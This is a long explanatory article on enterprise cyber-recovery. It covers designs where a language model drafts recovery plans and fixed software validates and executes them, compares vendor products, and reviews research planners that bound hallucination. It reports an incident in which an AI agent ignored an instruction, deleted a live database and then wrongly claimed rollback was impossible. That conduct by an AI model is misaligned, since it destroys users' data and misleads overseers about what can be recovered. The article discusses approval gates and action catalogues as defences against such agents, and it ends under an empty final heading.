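# Language Models That Plan and Software That Executes: Separating the Two in Cyber-Recovery and Other High-Stakes Enterprise Systems

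## What cyber-recovery involves and where planning ends and execution begins

Some enterprise systems split a risky job between two kinds of software. A language model, an AI system that produces text by predicting what comes next, drafts a plan that specifies the steps, their order and their settings. Ordinary software then checks the plan against fixed rules and carries it out one logged step at a time, without returning to the model for further instructions. The work is split this way because a language model can give different answers to the same request, which is much more tolerable in a draft than in a command that overwrites a database. Cyber-recovery, the work of restoring systems and data after an attack, is a hard test for this design because the job is urgent and the attacker may have had access to both the evidence and the backups.

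### Why an attack is not like a flood

Organisations have long prepared for floods, fires and failed disks through disaster recovery, which usually means keeping a second copy of everything somewhere else and switching to it when the first fails. IBM, in *What is cyber recovery?*, classes cyber-recovery as one type of disaster recovery, and the two share many methods. But a cyber-recovery team can take less for granted, because an attacker, unlike a flood, may deliberately target the backups. The Cloud Security Alliance (2026), an industry body, points out that copies in several regions protect a company against losing one region, but an attacker with an administrator's stolen credential can alter or delete data in all of them, including backups.

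Ransomware groups, criminals who encrypt a victim's data and demand payment for the key, deliberately attack the systems that victims need to recover. *M-Trends 2026* (Kutscher, 2026), which summarises a year of investigations by Mandiant, Google's incident-response business, reports that these groups went after backup systems, identity services and the consoles that manage virtual machines. Kutscher calls this recovery denial.

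The newest backup is the best one to use after a disk failure because it loses the least work, but after an intrusion it may contain whatever the intruder planted or changed. The team therefore wants the newest recovery point (the moment in time to which a backup restores a system) from before the intrusion, and can find it only by working out when the intrusion began. Success is also measured differently. Cohesity, in *What Is Cyber Recovery Orchestration?*, counts a disaster recovery as successful when it meets its targets for downtime and lost data, and a cyber-recovery as successful when clean systems return with no reinfection. Cohesity sells recovery software, but this distinction doesn't depend on its products.

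Stolen identities cause the problems that are hardest to fix. Many companies keep their accounts, passwords and permissions in a central directory, often Microsoft's Active Directory, which other systems check before granting access. The security company Sophos, in *The State of Ransomware 2026* (2026), surveyed 2,158 IT and security leaders whose organisations had suffered a ransomware attack. They reported that 79% of the attacks began with stolen credentials or an attempt to steal them. Microsoft warns in *Planning for Compromise* that once an attacker reaches the directory with high privileges, nobody can ever make it completely trustworthy again without a known good backup or a record of every change the attacker made. The directory's servers replicate changes to one another, so a change to one copy spreads to the others. Yet Microsoft's step-by-step guide to rebuilding a directory,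 *Active Directory Forest Recovery*, omits security advice for a directory that an attacker has compromised, though it does add a reset of administrators' passwords if the team suspects an attack.

The order in which systems are restored matters after a flood as well as after an attack. NIST, the US standards agency, says in its *Guide for Cybersecurity Event Recovery* (2016) that an identity server often has to come back before files, messaging and other services. It also warns of dependencies that are easy to overlook, such as an employee who sends a result from one system to a colleague, who types it into another. An attack complicates recovery further because the identity server, which often has to come back first, is also a system that attackers especially want to control.

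### An invented company, attacked on a Tuesday

Take an invented company with five systems. Each takes a known time to restore, and most cannot start until another is running.

| System | Restore time (hours) | Needs first | Earliest start (hour) | Earliest finish (hour) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Identity service | 2 | nothing | 0 | 2 |
| Database | 5 | identity service | 2 | 7 |
| Application | 1 | database | 7 | 8 |
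| Website | 0.5 | application | 8 | 8.5 |
| File server | 3 | identity service | 2 | 5 |

The team can restore the file server while it restores the database, so the file server adds nothing to the total time. Recovery still takes at least 8.5 hours, because the systems from the identity service to the website must be restored in order. Restoring every system one at a time would take 11.5 hours.

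The company backs up everything at 01:00 each night. An intruder gets in at 14:00 on Tuesday. The first alert comes at 09:00 on Thursday, 43 hours later, and encryption starts at 03:00 on Friday. By then, the backups from Wednesday, Thursday and Friday were all made after the break-in, so the last clean one is Tuesday's, made 13 hours before the intruder got in.

These timings are ordinary. Sophos analysed 661 of its own cases in *Nowhere, man* (2026) and found that the median dwell time, the period between intrusion and detection, was three days. Attackers launched 88% of the ransomware outside business hours. Kutscher gives a median dwell time of 14 days for Mandiant's investigations, which include espionage campaigns that ran for months. Most of Sophos' cases came from organisations with fewer than 1,000 employees. A company that kept only seven nightly backups would still have a clean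 copy after the invented attack, but it would have none if the intruder went unnoticed for 14 days.

### The recovery, stage by stage

The team first scopes the damage by searching records of logins, network traffic and administrative changes for the earliest plausible sign of the intruder. In the procedure that Amazon's cloud business, AWS, sets out in *Cyber resilience on AWS* (2026), only backups from before that sign are candidates for restoring. The search depends on logs that Sophos' investigators often found missing, and some firewalls kept only 24 hours' worth by default.

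If the invented company kept only one day of logs, a team starting work at 08:00 on Friday would see nothing older than 08:00 on Thursday. The team would assume the attack began with Thursday's 09:00 alert and choose that day's 01:00 backup, made when the intruder had already been inside for 35 hours. Even with good logs, somebody has to judge whether an odd login on Tuesday afternoon was the break-in or a colleague travelling. Deciding when to start recovery also takes judgement. NIST warns that starting too early can alert an intruder and provoke a change of tactics. The company faces this choice in the 18 hours between the alert and the encryption.

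Once the boundary is set at Tuesday 14:00, choosing the recovery point is nearly mechanical. The team tests the newest backup from before that time and, if it fails, tries the previous night's. People are tempted to reconsider because restoring Tuesday's backup loses 74 hours of work, while Friday's would lose two. A sales director will ask whether Wednesday's copy is safe enough to use, and someone with authority has to answer. AWS has the company record who approved the choice and why.

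The team restores into a clean room, an isolated environment with no network path to production, so that anything harmful in the backup can't spread there. This stage is mostly routine if someone planned it in advance. AWS rebuilds servers and network settings from stored templates, restores business data from backup, and issues new passwords and keys, since the attacker may still have the old ones. AWS acknowledges that this assumes the attacker didn't alter the templates. The team can start building the empty servers while investigators are still determining the boundary, but it loads data into them only after the approval. The 8.5 hours in the example cover only the restoring.

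Much of the restoration is scripted. Commvault's *Pre- and post-configuration runbook steps for Active Directory forest recovery* includes steps such as turning off Windows updates on a recovered server, and labels each one mandatory, recommended or skippable. Operators still have to use some judgement. For example, they may skip the check for current Commvault software if "confident" that the backup already contains it. Commvault's *Manual runbook steps for Active Directory forest recovery* has a person verify that the clean room is cut off from production, then pauses for confirmation before the domain is recovered.

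The restored copy then has to be inspected. A restore that finishes without errors proves that the backup was readable, but AWS treats its safety as a separate finding. A malware scan catches known encryption tools but can miss legitimate code, settings or data that an attacker has altered to look normal. To find those changes, AWS adds database consistency checks, comparisons with a known good configuration and a review of the logs. These checks are needed for Active Directory, which attackers in Sophos' cases went for a median of 3.4 hours after getting in. At that pace, the company's intruder would reach it before 17:30 on Tuesday, and Wednesday's 01:00 backup could include a new administrator account with an inconspicuous name. A malware scanner would not normally flag the account, because an account is not malware. Software can list such accounts, but a person has to decide whether an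 unexplained one belongs to the intruder or to the IT department.

If a copy fails inspection, the team has to go back to an older one. The company would have to use Monday's copy and lose another 24 hours of work. AWS tests candidate backups before the full restore because a team that discovers the problem only at the end may have to repeat the 8.5 hours.

The last stage is the return to production. Software handles the routine work of moving traffic by updating the address records, and automatic health checks hold visitors back until the new systems respond. Deciding to move the traffic requires more judgment. In a fictional ransomware case from NIST, the recovery team receives approval to put the restored machines back into service only after security staff, incident responders and outside experts confirm that the machines are free of known traces of the attack. Monitoring continues afterwards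 in case the intruder kept a way in.

### Where the line falls

Most of the judgement in a recovery goes into a few decisions, each of which leads to a lot of routine work. A system that separates planning from execution is meant to get those decisions written down before the routine work starts.

The planner, here a language model, proposes a written plan that specifies the steps, their order, settings and conditions before anything runs. For the invented company, the plan might be to restore the identity service from Tuesday's 01:00 backup into the clean room and reset the administrators' passwords, then restore the database and the file server in parallel, followed by the application and the website. It would then require inspections and a person's approval before any traffic is moved. Every step has to come from the action catalogue, a fixed list of permitted operations such as restoring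 a named backup to a named environment. A validator, software with fixed rules, accepts or rejects the plan; it would reject one that restored the website before the application. The executor then carries out the accepted plan without consulting the model. Execution is deterministic when the same plan, inputs and observed responses always produce the same sequence of steps, but a bad plan can also be executed deterministically.

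The plan records the judgement about when the intruder broke in as a time, such as "Tuesday 14:00". Investigators may have argued over that time all night, or a language model may have inferred it from the logs, but the executor treats it like any other setting. A validator can confirm that the chosen backup is older than this boundary, but it needs independent evidence of when the intruder arrived to check the boundary itself. If the plan had wrongly put the break-in at Thursday 09:00, the same software could have followed the correct order, logged every step and still restored Thursday's compromised copy.

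### Runbooks, playbooks and robot plans

Apart from the language model, the parts of this design are old. Mainframe operators kept binders of instructions for running their machines and handling faults, and the word "runbook" now covers any procedure prepared in advance for an operational task. Many runbooks are still documents. In *When Prevention Can't Keep Up*, Commvault objects that people need time, clarity and access to follow a runbook in a Word file, and may not have them in a crisis. It argues for scripts that run the sequence and test each result before moving on. Commvault sells such scripts, but NIST, which does not sell recovery products, had already advised organisations in 2016 to automate recovery procedures as much as possible because people make mistakes in a crisis.

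Security teams have their own version, the playbook, which NIST defines as a plan of actionable steps for recovering from an attack. A playbook can focus on one kind of attack. Software that coordinates and automates such responses is called security orchestration. The standards body OASIS maintains CACAO, a machine-readable format for playbooks.

The review *Large Language Models for Recovery Plan Generation in Internet-Connected Critical Infrastructures* (2026) describes even well-written playbooks as necessarily incomplete, since nobody can anticipate every combination of damaged equipment, contradictory readings and absent staff. People therefore rework them under time pressure. In NIST's ransomware case, for example, the team customises its playbook to isolate the infected machines and later adds the time of infection so that it can find the right backups.

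The newer design gives this reworking to a language model. The review rates language models highly for drawing together scattered manuals, tickets and logs, but poorly where safe action requires deterministic guarantees, and it considers autonomous execution of recoveries premature. The review covers power, water and similar infrastructure, where a wrong step can injure people, so its caution applies only partly to an office network. Its assessment of the models' strengths and weaknesses applies more fully, and is the best argument for letting the model draft plans but not execute them.

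Around 1970, AI researchers at the Stanford Research Institute separated planning from execution in a similar way in their robot Shakey. Its planner, STRIPS, described each action by its effects and by its preconditions, which must be true before the action may run. It then searched for a sequence of actions that would reach the goal. A separate program, PLANEX, carried out the plan and checked along the way whether the remaining steps still applied. Recovery systems that use a language model keep this division but replace the planner with one that doesn't guarantee sound plans. STRIPS allowed an action only where its preconditions held, so a finished plan was sound as long as the description of the world was accurate. A language model can write a fluent plan that starts the website before its database exists, and the validator has to catch the error.

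## How recovery products divide the work between model and software

In most recovery products on sale in late 2026, people or ordinary software set the order of the steps in advance, so a language model has little chance to make a mistake such as starting a website before its database. Commvault, Rubrik, Cohesity and Veeam all sell backup and recovery software with AI features, but they give the AI quite different jobs. Salesforce, which sells software for sales and customer service, divides the work in a similar way for tasks such as bank transfers.

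| Product | What the AI proposes | What fixed software does | Who approves | What the vendor leaves undisclosed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Commvault Arlie Recover | A response plan for one virtual machine | Runs a clean room runbook | An operator, by clicking Run | Which choices a language model makes |
| Commvault Agent Studio | A workflow of triggers, conditions and actions | Runs the saved workflow | An administrator, before saving it | How software checks a proposed workflow |
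| Rubrik AI | A recovery plan or a single fix | Carries out operations from a permitted list | The customer, but Rubrik's accounts differ on how often | Whether one approval can cover a whole recovery |
| Cohesity RecoveryAgent | No plan; AI flags suspicious backups | Runs a blueprint that the customer wrote | The customer, at pauses set in the blueprint | What an outside AI assistant may change |
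| Veeam Intelligence | Operations, in a chat window | Runs a set of supported actions | The user, before each operation | Which recovery operations it supports |
| Salesforce Agent Script | Replies, and calls to actions that the script has unlocked | Runs the script's rules and checks | The script's author, in advance | The compiled script that actually runs |

The evidence for these rows varies in quality. Commvault and Veeam publish user instructions for Arlie Recover and Veeam Intelligence, and Salesforce publishes a technical guide. The rows for Agent Studio, Rubrik AI and RecoveryAgent are based on product pages and announcements, which are marketing material and therefore weaker evidence of what the software does.

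### Arlie Recover and its five actions

Arlie Recover, part of Commvault's AI assistant Arlie, responds to infected machines. According to Commvault's newest instructions, *Executing an Automated Threat Response Plan Using Arlie Recover*, it works only on virtual machines in Azure, Microsoft's cloud, where a scan has already found a threat. The machine must have a backup in Commvault's Air Gap Protect storage, and somebody must have built a clean room in the same Azure region. An administrator must also have switched the feature on. Arlie Recover could not restore the invented company's identity service if the company ran it on its own hardware.

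An operator starts from a list of what Commvault calls AI-generated response plans, picks the affected machine and clicks "Review & execute". An agent within Arlie, called Swiftly, checks that the region has a clean room. The operator then reviews five planned actions: stop the automatic deletion of the machine's old backups, create a recovery group, select an existing clean room, select the "optimal clean recovery point" and execute the clean room runbook. Swiftly asks for input only where it needs a decision. The operator clicks Run, and Swiftly completes the rest.

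Commvault lists the same five actions for every incident, so very little planning remains. Only the settings vary, mainly the clean room and the recovery point. A machine with seven nightly backups, in a region with one clean room, has seven possible plans, one for each backup. By contrast, a team could restore the invented company's five systems one at a time in 120 orders, only four of which respect the dependencies. Finding one of those four is planning in the ordinary sense, but the instructions for Arlie Recover cover one machine, so somebody else has to decide the order of the others.

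Even the choice among seven backups may not need a language model. In Commvault's earlier version of the same instructions, the automatic option picked the most recent clean version, a rule that a few lines of ordinary code could apply. The newer instructions don't define "optimal". A demonstration that Truth in IT describes begins with an alert about suspicious encryption and produces a plan "tailored to the affected asset". But the operator again goes through a fixed series of stages, and the tailoring seems to consist of filling in the settings.

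A plan with one blank to fill in has few ways to go wrong, so none of this is a defect. Most of the risk moves to the step that decides whether a backup is clean, which a malware scan alone can't establish.

The versions also differ in how much they leave to the operator. In the earlier one, the operator set how long to keep old backups, named a new clean room, chose where to restore the machine and confirmed which scans would run afterwards. Software that Commvault called "backend automation" then generated the runbook. In the newer version, Swiftly makes most of these choices, and the list of five actions doesn't include scans after the restore. Commvault's *Threat Scan*, an overview of the same feature, describes more operator control than the newer procedure gives. In the overview, the operator still reviews the retention period and the scans, and can choose the recovery point manually.

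Commvault doesn't state that the model plays no part after the operator clicks Run. It tells operators to retry a plan that fails because of "a temporary Arlie service issue", so some part of Arlie must be working during the recovery. That part may be ordinary software, but these pages aren't enough to confirm that execution is deterministic.

### Agent Studio drafts the workflow in advance

In Commvault's other product, the model writes more. Commvault announced the product as AI Studio in April 2026 (Milburn, 2026, *Commvault announces new AI capabilities for data and recovery management*) and now calls it Agent Studio. An administrator describes a task in plain language. According to the product page (Commvault, *Agent Studio*), the software then proposes a workflow with explicit triggers, conditions and actions, which the administrator can correct and save. The administrator also sets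 which tools the workflow may use.

Commvault's *From Experimentation to Operation* gives the example of an administrator who asks for an agent that detects when storage trouble starts to affect backups and helps to fix it. The administrator can reorder the proposed steps or change how often the check runs. While the workflow is running, some steps may call the model again to summarise something, generate a recommendation or draft a notification. Commvault shows these calls as steps in the workflow, which is better than hiding them. Two runs of the same saved workflow can still produce different text, and they could take different paths if a later condition depended on a recommendation. Commvault doesn't say whether it allows such conditions.

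This resembles the separation of planning from execution described earlier, except that the workflow is drafted when no attack is under way, so the administrator has time to read and test it. It is hard to tell how much of this exists, because *From Experimentation to Operation* is written almost entirely in the future tense, and the product page refers customers to the documentation or to Commvault for current availability.

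### Rubrik's accounts of who approves

Rubrik AI, which uses Anthropic's models, appears to plan more than the other recovery products here. On 9 June 2026, Rubrik (2026) announced that customers define a business outcome and the software "reasons and autonomously acts" to deliver it. According to a launch post that Rubrik (2026) published the same day, Rubrik AI identifies the last clean state, builds a plan from a map of which applications depend on which, and restores computing, network and data in sequence "without waiting for human sign-off at each stage". It stops for a person before doing anything it can't undo.

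On its later product page, Rubrik describes stricter controls. It says that every write action, meaning any action that changes something, shows exactly what will change and waits for the customer's explicit approval. Customers can't turn on automatic approval. Rubrik AI can propose only operations on a pre-approved list, and it logs each one whether or not the customer approves it.

Six days after the launch post, THE Journal's *Rubrik Brings Agentic AI to Its Flagship Cyber Resilience Platform* (2026) reported that Rubrik's product page already promised action only after customer approval, so the promise was probably not a later tightening of the rules. Rubrik's *Agentic Cyber Resilience* has a third wording, in which the customer's team approves "the decisions that matter". In September, a company press release carried by ITWeb as *Rubrik brings agentic AI to cyber recovery with launch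 of Rubrik MCP* (2026) still called Rubrik AI an "autonomous execution engine".

A single approval for the whole recovery plan would fit the launch post, but it would fit the later page only if Rubrik counts the whole recovery as one write action. Otherwise, the invented company would have to approve at least five times, once for each system. Rubrik's public descriptions don't make clear which applies, so a customer would have to run a test recovery and count the approval prompts.

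The list of permitted operations, called an action catalogue, protects a company far better if it leaves out the deletion of backups than if it includes nearly every operation. Rubrik says its AI works across more than 1,000 operations but doesn't publish which of them are on the list.

The September release also introduced Rubrik MCP. MCP stands for Model Context Protocol, a standard way for language models to call other software. A team can use Rubrik MCP to save a multi-step recovery as a reusable "deterministic" tool that any connected AI assistant can run. Saving the steps would fix their order, but the assistant would presumably still choose when to run the tool and with what settings, including the recovery point, so it could still choose the wrong one.

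### Blueprints at Cohesity, approvals at Veeam

People do the planning in Cohesity's RecoveryAgent, despite its name. Cohesity's (2025) release announcement describes a blueprint in which the customer lists the systems to recover, their settings, the scans to run and the timing. The customer can add pauses for manual review, custom scripts, and checks for settings that have drifted from the blueprint. The AI that Cohesity mentions looks for suspicious patterns in backups. A product brief from the same summer (Cohesity, 2025) emphasizes rehearsal and also describes no language model that writes blueprints. RecoveryAgent therefore clearly separates planning from execution, but it does so in the traditional way, by having people write the runbook.

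A recovery product can now work with an outside language model. Techzine reported that Cohesity Maestro would let teams use RecoveryAgent from Anthropic's Claude, OpenAI's ChatGPT or Google's Gemini, with the same access permissions as before. Cohesity said RecoveryAgent's connection was available immediately and the full interface would follow later in the year. In November, *When AI Agents Go Rogue* (Kovar, 2026) reported that Cohesity had prototypes working with Claude, and Cohesity's chief executive, Sanjay Poonen, gave no date for Maestro's general release.

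If the connected assistant can only start a finished blueprint, people still do the planning, but if it can edit a blueprint or call recovery functions one by one, it becomes the planner. Cohesity hasn't described a validator that would check the assistant's plans. Access permissions wouldn't be a substitute, because they control whether a user may restore the database but don't establish whether Thursday's backup is the right one to restore.

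Veeam's documentation is the most precise about permissions. Veeam Intelligence is a chat assistant inside the company's backup software. According to the version 13.1 user guide, its advanced mode can by default read data and perform non-destructive operations. An administrator has to enable "full administrative access" before the assistant can modify or delete data, and Veeam warns that this allows potentially destructive operations. In either case, the assistant requests approval before every operation. If a company never enables full access, the limit on destructive operations doesn't depend on anyone reading the approval prompts carefully.

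Veeam's summary of what is new in the version lists the supported actions, including controlling backup jobs, scanning for malware and "selected recovery operations", which it doesn't name. The user guide also mentions running administrative scripts. A script can contain almost anything, so including scripts makes the catalogue of actions less fixed, and Veeam doesn't say whether the assistant may write the script itself. The guide also doesn't describe a complete plan that someone approves before the first step. The user approves operations as they come up in the conversation, and so may approve one without knowing what the next will be.

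Veeam Intelligence needs an internet connection, and Rubrik AI can't run in an environment cut off from outside networks. A company that disconnects itself to contain an attack may lose its AI assistant just when it wants a recovery plan. Blueprints and scripts written beforehand can be used without access to a model.

### The same division in a bank transfer

Salesforce rebuilt Agentforce, its product for making AI agents, around a similar idea. In the previous version, a language model chose every step as it went, and identical requests could lead to different actions. In the current version, generally available since February 2026, the agent's author writes fixed rules and prompts in one file, using a language called Agent Script. According to Salesforce's guide for software architects, the rules run as code, and the model is called where the author has placed a prompt.

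The guide uses a bank transfer as an example. The agent collects the two account numbers and the amount. Code checks that the amount is above zero and within the transfer limit, then fetches the balance and checks that it is large enough. Until every check has passed, the transfer action isn't in the model's list of tools, so the model can't call it. After the checks pass, code fills in the accounts and the amount from stored values, so the model can't garble them. This is much stronger than a prompt that tells the model to check the balance first, because a model can ignore a prompt.

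Here a person writes the procedure and the model works within it, whereas in the recovery design the model drafts the procedure and has no further role. The model still decides when to call the transfer tool once that tool becomes available. Salesforce warns that if an action stays available after it has run, and the prompt doesn't clearly tell the model to stop, the model may call it repeatedly. A repeated transfer could pay someone twice. To prevent this, code should withdraw the action after its first use.

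According to the guide, the engine can also stop early and skip the checks placed after the model's turn if the script's author marks an action's output for direct display to the user. Both problems arise in the fixed part of the system, and an author who doesn't know about them can write an unsafe script without realizing it.

### Why vendors sell the separation

Vendors often promote these designs as explainable, but they have other commercial reasons for building them. One is that a team can rehearse a fixed procedure. Cohesity sells RecoveryAgent partly on customers' ability to run a blueprint before an attack and keep the result as evidence for regulators. In November 2026 Commvault introduced Recovery Studio, which runs automated runbooks across identity systems, applications, infrastructure and data. *Commvault Unveils Recovery Studio, Expands AgentRecover For AI Recovery* (Kovar,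 2026) quotes the company's Tim Zonca promising "extreme consistency, extreme reliability and repeatability". Neither company supports such promises with figures on how often recoveries succeed. A rehearsal is also evidence only about the plan rehearsed. If a model drafts a new plan during an attack, nobody has rehearsed it, however faithfully the software executes it, so repeatability is a better argument for drafting plans in advance.

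The cost of running a model matters more outside recovery. In Salesforce's old design, even a simple conversation took at least three calls to the model, and a task with several steps took five or more. Each call adds expense and delay, which add up for a business answering thousands of customers. Companies rarely have to recover from ransomware, and when they do, a day of lost trading would normally cost far more than the model. Even so, Veeam limits each licence to 200 questions in 24 hours, and Rubrik, which currently includes its AI at no extra charge, is considering charging by the amount of text the model processes.

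Customers are also wary. SiliconANGLE (2026) reported a Rubrik survey in which 86% of IT and security leaders expected AI agents to outpace their organisation's safeguards within a year, and only 23% said they could see everything their existing agents were doing. Rubrik sells tools for monitoring agents, so it benefits from those results. Milburn cites a Deloitte finding that 60% of AI leaders named risk and compliance worries and the difficulty of connecting older systems as main obstacles. The most telling evidence may come from Kevin Cronin, who would gain from talking up demand because his company resells Commvault's products. He told Kovar that connecting Commvault to a customer's AI was a logical step but that he didn't think most people had taken it yet.

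Some of this caution comes from well-known accidents. In July 2025 the software investor Jason Lemkin was building an application with Replit, a service whose AI agent writes and runs code. He had told the agent to make no further changes, but it deleted his live database, which held records on more than 1,200 executives. It then wrongly reported that a rollback was impossible, but Lemkin tried one anyway and recovered the data. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, apologised and said the company would separate development databases from live ones and was working on a mode in which the agent could only plan and discuss.

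Lemkin's instruction failed because it was only text in a prompt, and no software outside the model enforced it. An executor separate from the planner could have enforced a rule against deletion, but somebody would still have had to write it.

Recovery vendors use such accidents to sell their products. Rubrik's *Agentic Cyber Resilience* page cites an AI agent that wiped a database and its backups in nine seconds. Riley (2026) observed in *Rubrik turns its platform into an AI agent and ships Agent Cloud* that Rubrik tells companies they need to recover quickly when an agent does something destructive, and offers its own agents to do the recovering. Cohesity has connected its software to ServiceNow, a platform for managing business processes, so that an agent's deletion of data can trigger a recovery.

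Rubrik also promotes its product's speed, which is an argument against waiting for human approval. It points out that the fastest recorded attacker took 27 seconds to get from first access to moving through a network, and argued at launch that people can't respond at that pace. That is a good reason to block intruders automatically, but a weak reason to skip approval of a restore, which begins long after those 27 seconds. In the invented company, the restore takes 8.5 hours. A ten-minute pause before each of the five systems would add 40 minutes, or about 8%, because the file server's pause overlaps with work on the database. Attackers tend to strike outside business hours, and the delay would be much longer if the only person who could approve were asleep, but a company can fix that with an on-call rota.

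## How a language model drafts a recovery plan

Recovery vendors publish little about how their models arrive at a plan, but researchers have published much more. Three papers from 2026, all co-written by the security researcher Kim Hammar, describe planners that read the evidence of an attack and write the recovery steps. Each planner adds a different safeguard against hallucination, the tendency of language models to produce plausible but wrong text.

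### From logs to a list of actions

A planner needs logs and alerts as evidence of what the attacker did, a map of which systems depend on which, and a list of the backups that the team could restore. For the invented company, these are the login records and Thursday's 09:00 alert, the table of dependencies, and the nightly 01:00 backups. The planner should turn these into an ordered list of actions, each with its settings and a reason.

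Hammar, Alpcan and Lupu, in *Incident Response Planning Using a Lightweight Large Language Model with Reduced Hallucination*, give an example from a public collection of recorded attacks. Ransomware has infected a Windows XP server, and Snort, a program that watches network traffic, has logged the server's connections to the attacker. The reference plan, which the authors use to mark the model's answers, has six actions:

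1. Disconnect the server and block the attacker's address.
2. Search the network for other infected machines.
3. Copy the server's disk as evidence.
4. Wipe the server.
5. Replace Windows XP with a supported system.
6. Restore the data "from a trusted backup".

The sixth action leaves out the hardest decision, which is which backup to trust. Hammar, Alpcan and Lupu (2026), in *Hallucination-Resistant Security Planning with a Large Language Model*, print a prompt that gives the model a description of the system, the logs, the progress so far and the actions already taken. It has no separate place for a list of backups. The model returns one action at a time, with a short explanation. (An attacker can write some of what appears in logs, which creates a separate danger.)

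The prompt also gives the model the ideal order of work: contain the attack, gather information, preserve evidence, remove the attacker, harden the system and restore services. People have therefore fixed the outline, much as Commvault fixed Arlie Recover's five actions, but the model can write any action within it because it isn't restricted to a catalogue.

All three planners track progress with six markers, one for each of these stages, and treat the recovery as complete once all six are set. None of the markers records which backup the team restored.

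### Looking ahead before choosing

The planner that Hammar and colleagues presented at NDSS, a security conference, in February 2026 uses a small model, DeepSeek-R1-14B. They fine-tuned it, or trained it further, on 68,000 incidents paired with suitable responses. Only 500 of these examples came from attacks on their own test network. Two larger models, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and OpenAI's o3, generated the rest.

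For each incident, the planner extracts identifiers from the logs, such as the reference number of a software flaw, and looks them up in outside databases. This helps with flaws discovered after the model was trained. In the paper's example, a model with no information about a 2021 flaw suggests only isolating the affected machine, but with the retrieved information it suggests fixes for that flaw.

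The planner then writes three candidates for the next action. For each one, the same model simulates the rest of the recovery three times, predicting the effect of each step until all six markers are set. The planner keeps the candidate with the shortest average predicted recovery and repeats the process for the next action.

Hammar and colleagues count an action as hallucinated if it brings the recovery no closer. They prove that lookahead will avoid such actions if at least one candidate is useful and

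δ > 2η × J × (J′ + 1)

Here δ is the least time that any useful action saves. J is the longest expected recovery time in reality, and J′ is the longest in the model's predictions. η is the model's worst error in predicting the effect of an action, on a scale from 0 to 2.

This condition is demanding. In the ransomware example, if each of the six actions takes one unit of time, δ is 1 and J and J′ are both 6, so η must be below 1/84, or about 0.012. This means the model could put at most about 0.6% of its probability on wrong outcomes, for any action at any stage of the recovery. The proof also assumes enough simulations to average out chance, while the paper's experiments used three per candidate. Lookahead may still work when the condition fails, but the proof doesn't guarantee it.

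A second result covers the possibility that every candidate is useless. If a share h of the model's actions are hallucinated, and each attempt is independent, then N candidates are all hallucinated with probability h^N. Nobody knows h exactly, so the authors estimate it from a sample of L actions. The chance that the true rate exceeds the estimate by ε or more is at most

exp(−2ε²L)

With the 30 sampled actions, 99% confidence requires a margin of about 28 percentage points. If the sample showed a rate of 20%, the cautious figure would be 48%, and the chance that all three candidates are useless would be at most 0.48³, or about 11%. Generating ten candidates would bring that chance below 0.1% but take more computing.

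The formula is unreliable because it assumes that the attempts fail independently. Suppose the model always fails on one incident in five and never fails on the others. With an overall failure rate of 20%, the formula gives a 0.8% chance of three useless candidates. The real chance is 20%, because an error in interpreting the incident makes all three attempts fail. The model is more likely to fail this way on an incident unlike any in its training examples.

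### Holding back when predictions disagree

The planner in *Hallucination-Resistant Security Planning* also generates three candidates, but it can reject them all. The model predicts how much time would remain after each candidate, and a formula turns the spread of the predictions into a score between 0 and 1:

consistency = exp(−0.9 × the average squared distance from the mean)

In the paper's example, a model considers three responses to an attack on a database: isolating the server, blocking the attacker's address or updating the firewall. If it predicts remaining times of 10, 12 and 11 units, the score is 0.55. If it predicts 5, 60 and 120, the score is practically zero. The paper presents the first set as an example of similar estimates, but the planner in its experiments abstains at a score of 0.9 or below, so it would abstain in both cases. Whole-number predictions pass only if all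 three are identical. Because the score compares only predicted times, three contradictory actions can pass if the model predicts the same remaining time for each.

When the planner abstains, it gets feedback on the action it would have chosen, either from an expert or from a digital twin, a virtual copy of the affected systems where the action can do no harm. The planner adds this feedback to the prompt and generates new candidate actions.

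To set the threshold, Hammar and colleagues collected 100 sets of candidates in which the planner's preferred action was hallucinated. For a 5% limit, their formula puts the threshold at the 96th-lowest consistency score, so at most four of the 100 would have passed. If new cases come from the same distribution as those 100, a hallucinated action has at most a 5% chance of passing.

The share of accepted actions that are hallucinated can still be above 5%, depending on how often the planner's preferred action is hallucinated. Suppose the planner makes 1,000 decisions, its preferred action is hallucinated in 200 of them, and it accepts half of the good ones. It would accept up to 10 of the 200 hallucinated actions and 400 of the 800 good ones, so at most about 2% of the accepted actions would be hallucinated. Now suppose the attack is unfamiliar and the preferred action is hallucinated 900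 times. Under the same 5% limit, the planner could accept 45 hallucinated actions and only 50 good ones, so nearly half of the accepted actions would be hallucinated. The limit might not hold either, because these cases would no longer resemble the 100 used to set the threshold.

The paper also proves that repeated feedback eventually leads the planner to the best action. After K rounds of feedback on a choice among A possible actions, the total shortfall compared with always choosing the best one is at most a constant times √(A × K × ln K). The proof assumes that the model updates its choices exactly as probability theory prescribes and that the feedback is right on average. The second assumption would fail if the digital twin lacked a server nobody knew about.

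The experiments are encouraging within these limits. Abstaining cut the rate of hallucinated actions from 6% to 2%, and the planner converged on a near-best action after about eight rounds of feedback. The planner requested feedback 2.24 times on average, and about half of those requests were unnecessary.

### Replanning when the alerts don't match

*In-Context Autonomous Network Incident Response* (Gao, Hammar and Li, 2026) addresses a different problem, which is that the planner's estimate of the attack may be wrong. The planner first estimates the attacker's tactics from the logs. It then simulates recoveries based on that estimate, much as the NDSS planner does, and also predicts the type and priority of the alerts that should follow each action. After an action runs, the planner compares these predictions with the actual alerts. If they differ substantially, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 selects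 a more likely tactic from a list of candidates, and the planner replans from that point.

Gao and colleagues don't bound the probability of hallucination. Their model predicted the recovery state exactly right in 98% of test cases, but an average error of 2% is more than three times the maximum the NDSS proof allows in the ransomware example. Its alert predictions were weaker, scoring between 0.74 and 0.88 for the most common attacks and 0.57 for normal activity, where 1 is perfect. A mismatch between predicted and actual alerts may therefore reflect ordinary traffic rather than a wrong guess about the attacker. If the attacker's real tactic isn't on the candidate list, GPT-5.2 can't choose it.

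This planner also revises its plan during the recovery. Planning stays separate from execution only if each revision is treated as a new plan, with its own checks and approval.

The prompt's six progress markers can change from "false" to "true" but never back. If the invented company's planner had marked the attack as assessed based on Thursday's alert, it couldn't have unmarked it when someone found Tuesday's login. *STAIR* (Jiang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) avoids this problem by letting its planner return to an earlier stage when new evidence appears. The system also keeps an updated graph of affected machines, attacker activity and unresolved problems, because a service can be running again while the intruder still holds a stolen password. It scored 0.95 on the held-out part of a 44-case test, about 10% above the strongest alternative.

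### What "recovery time" means in the tests

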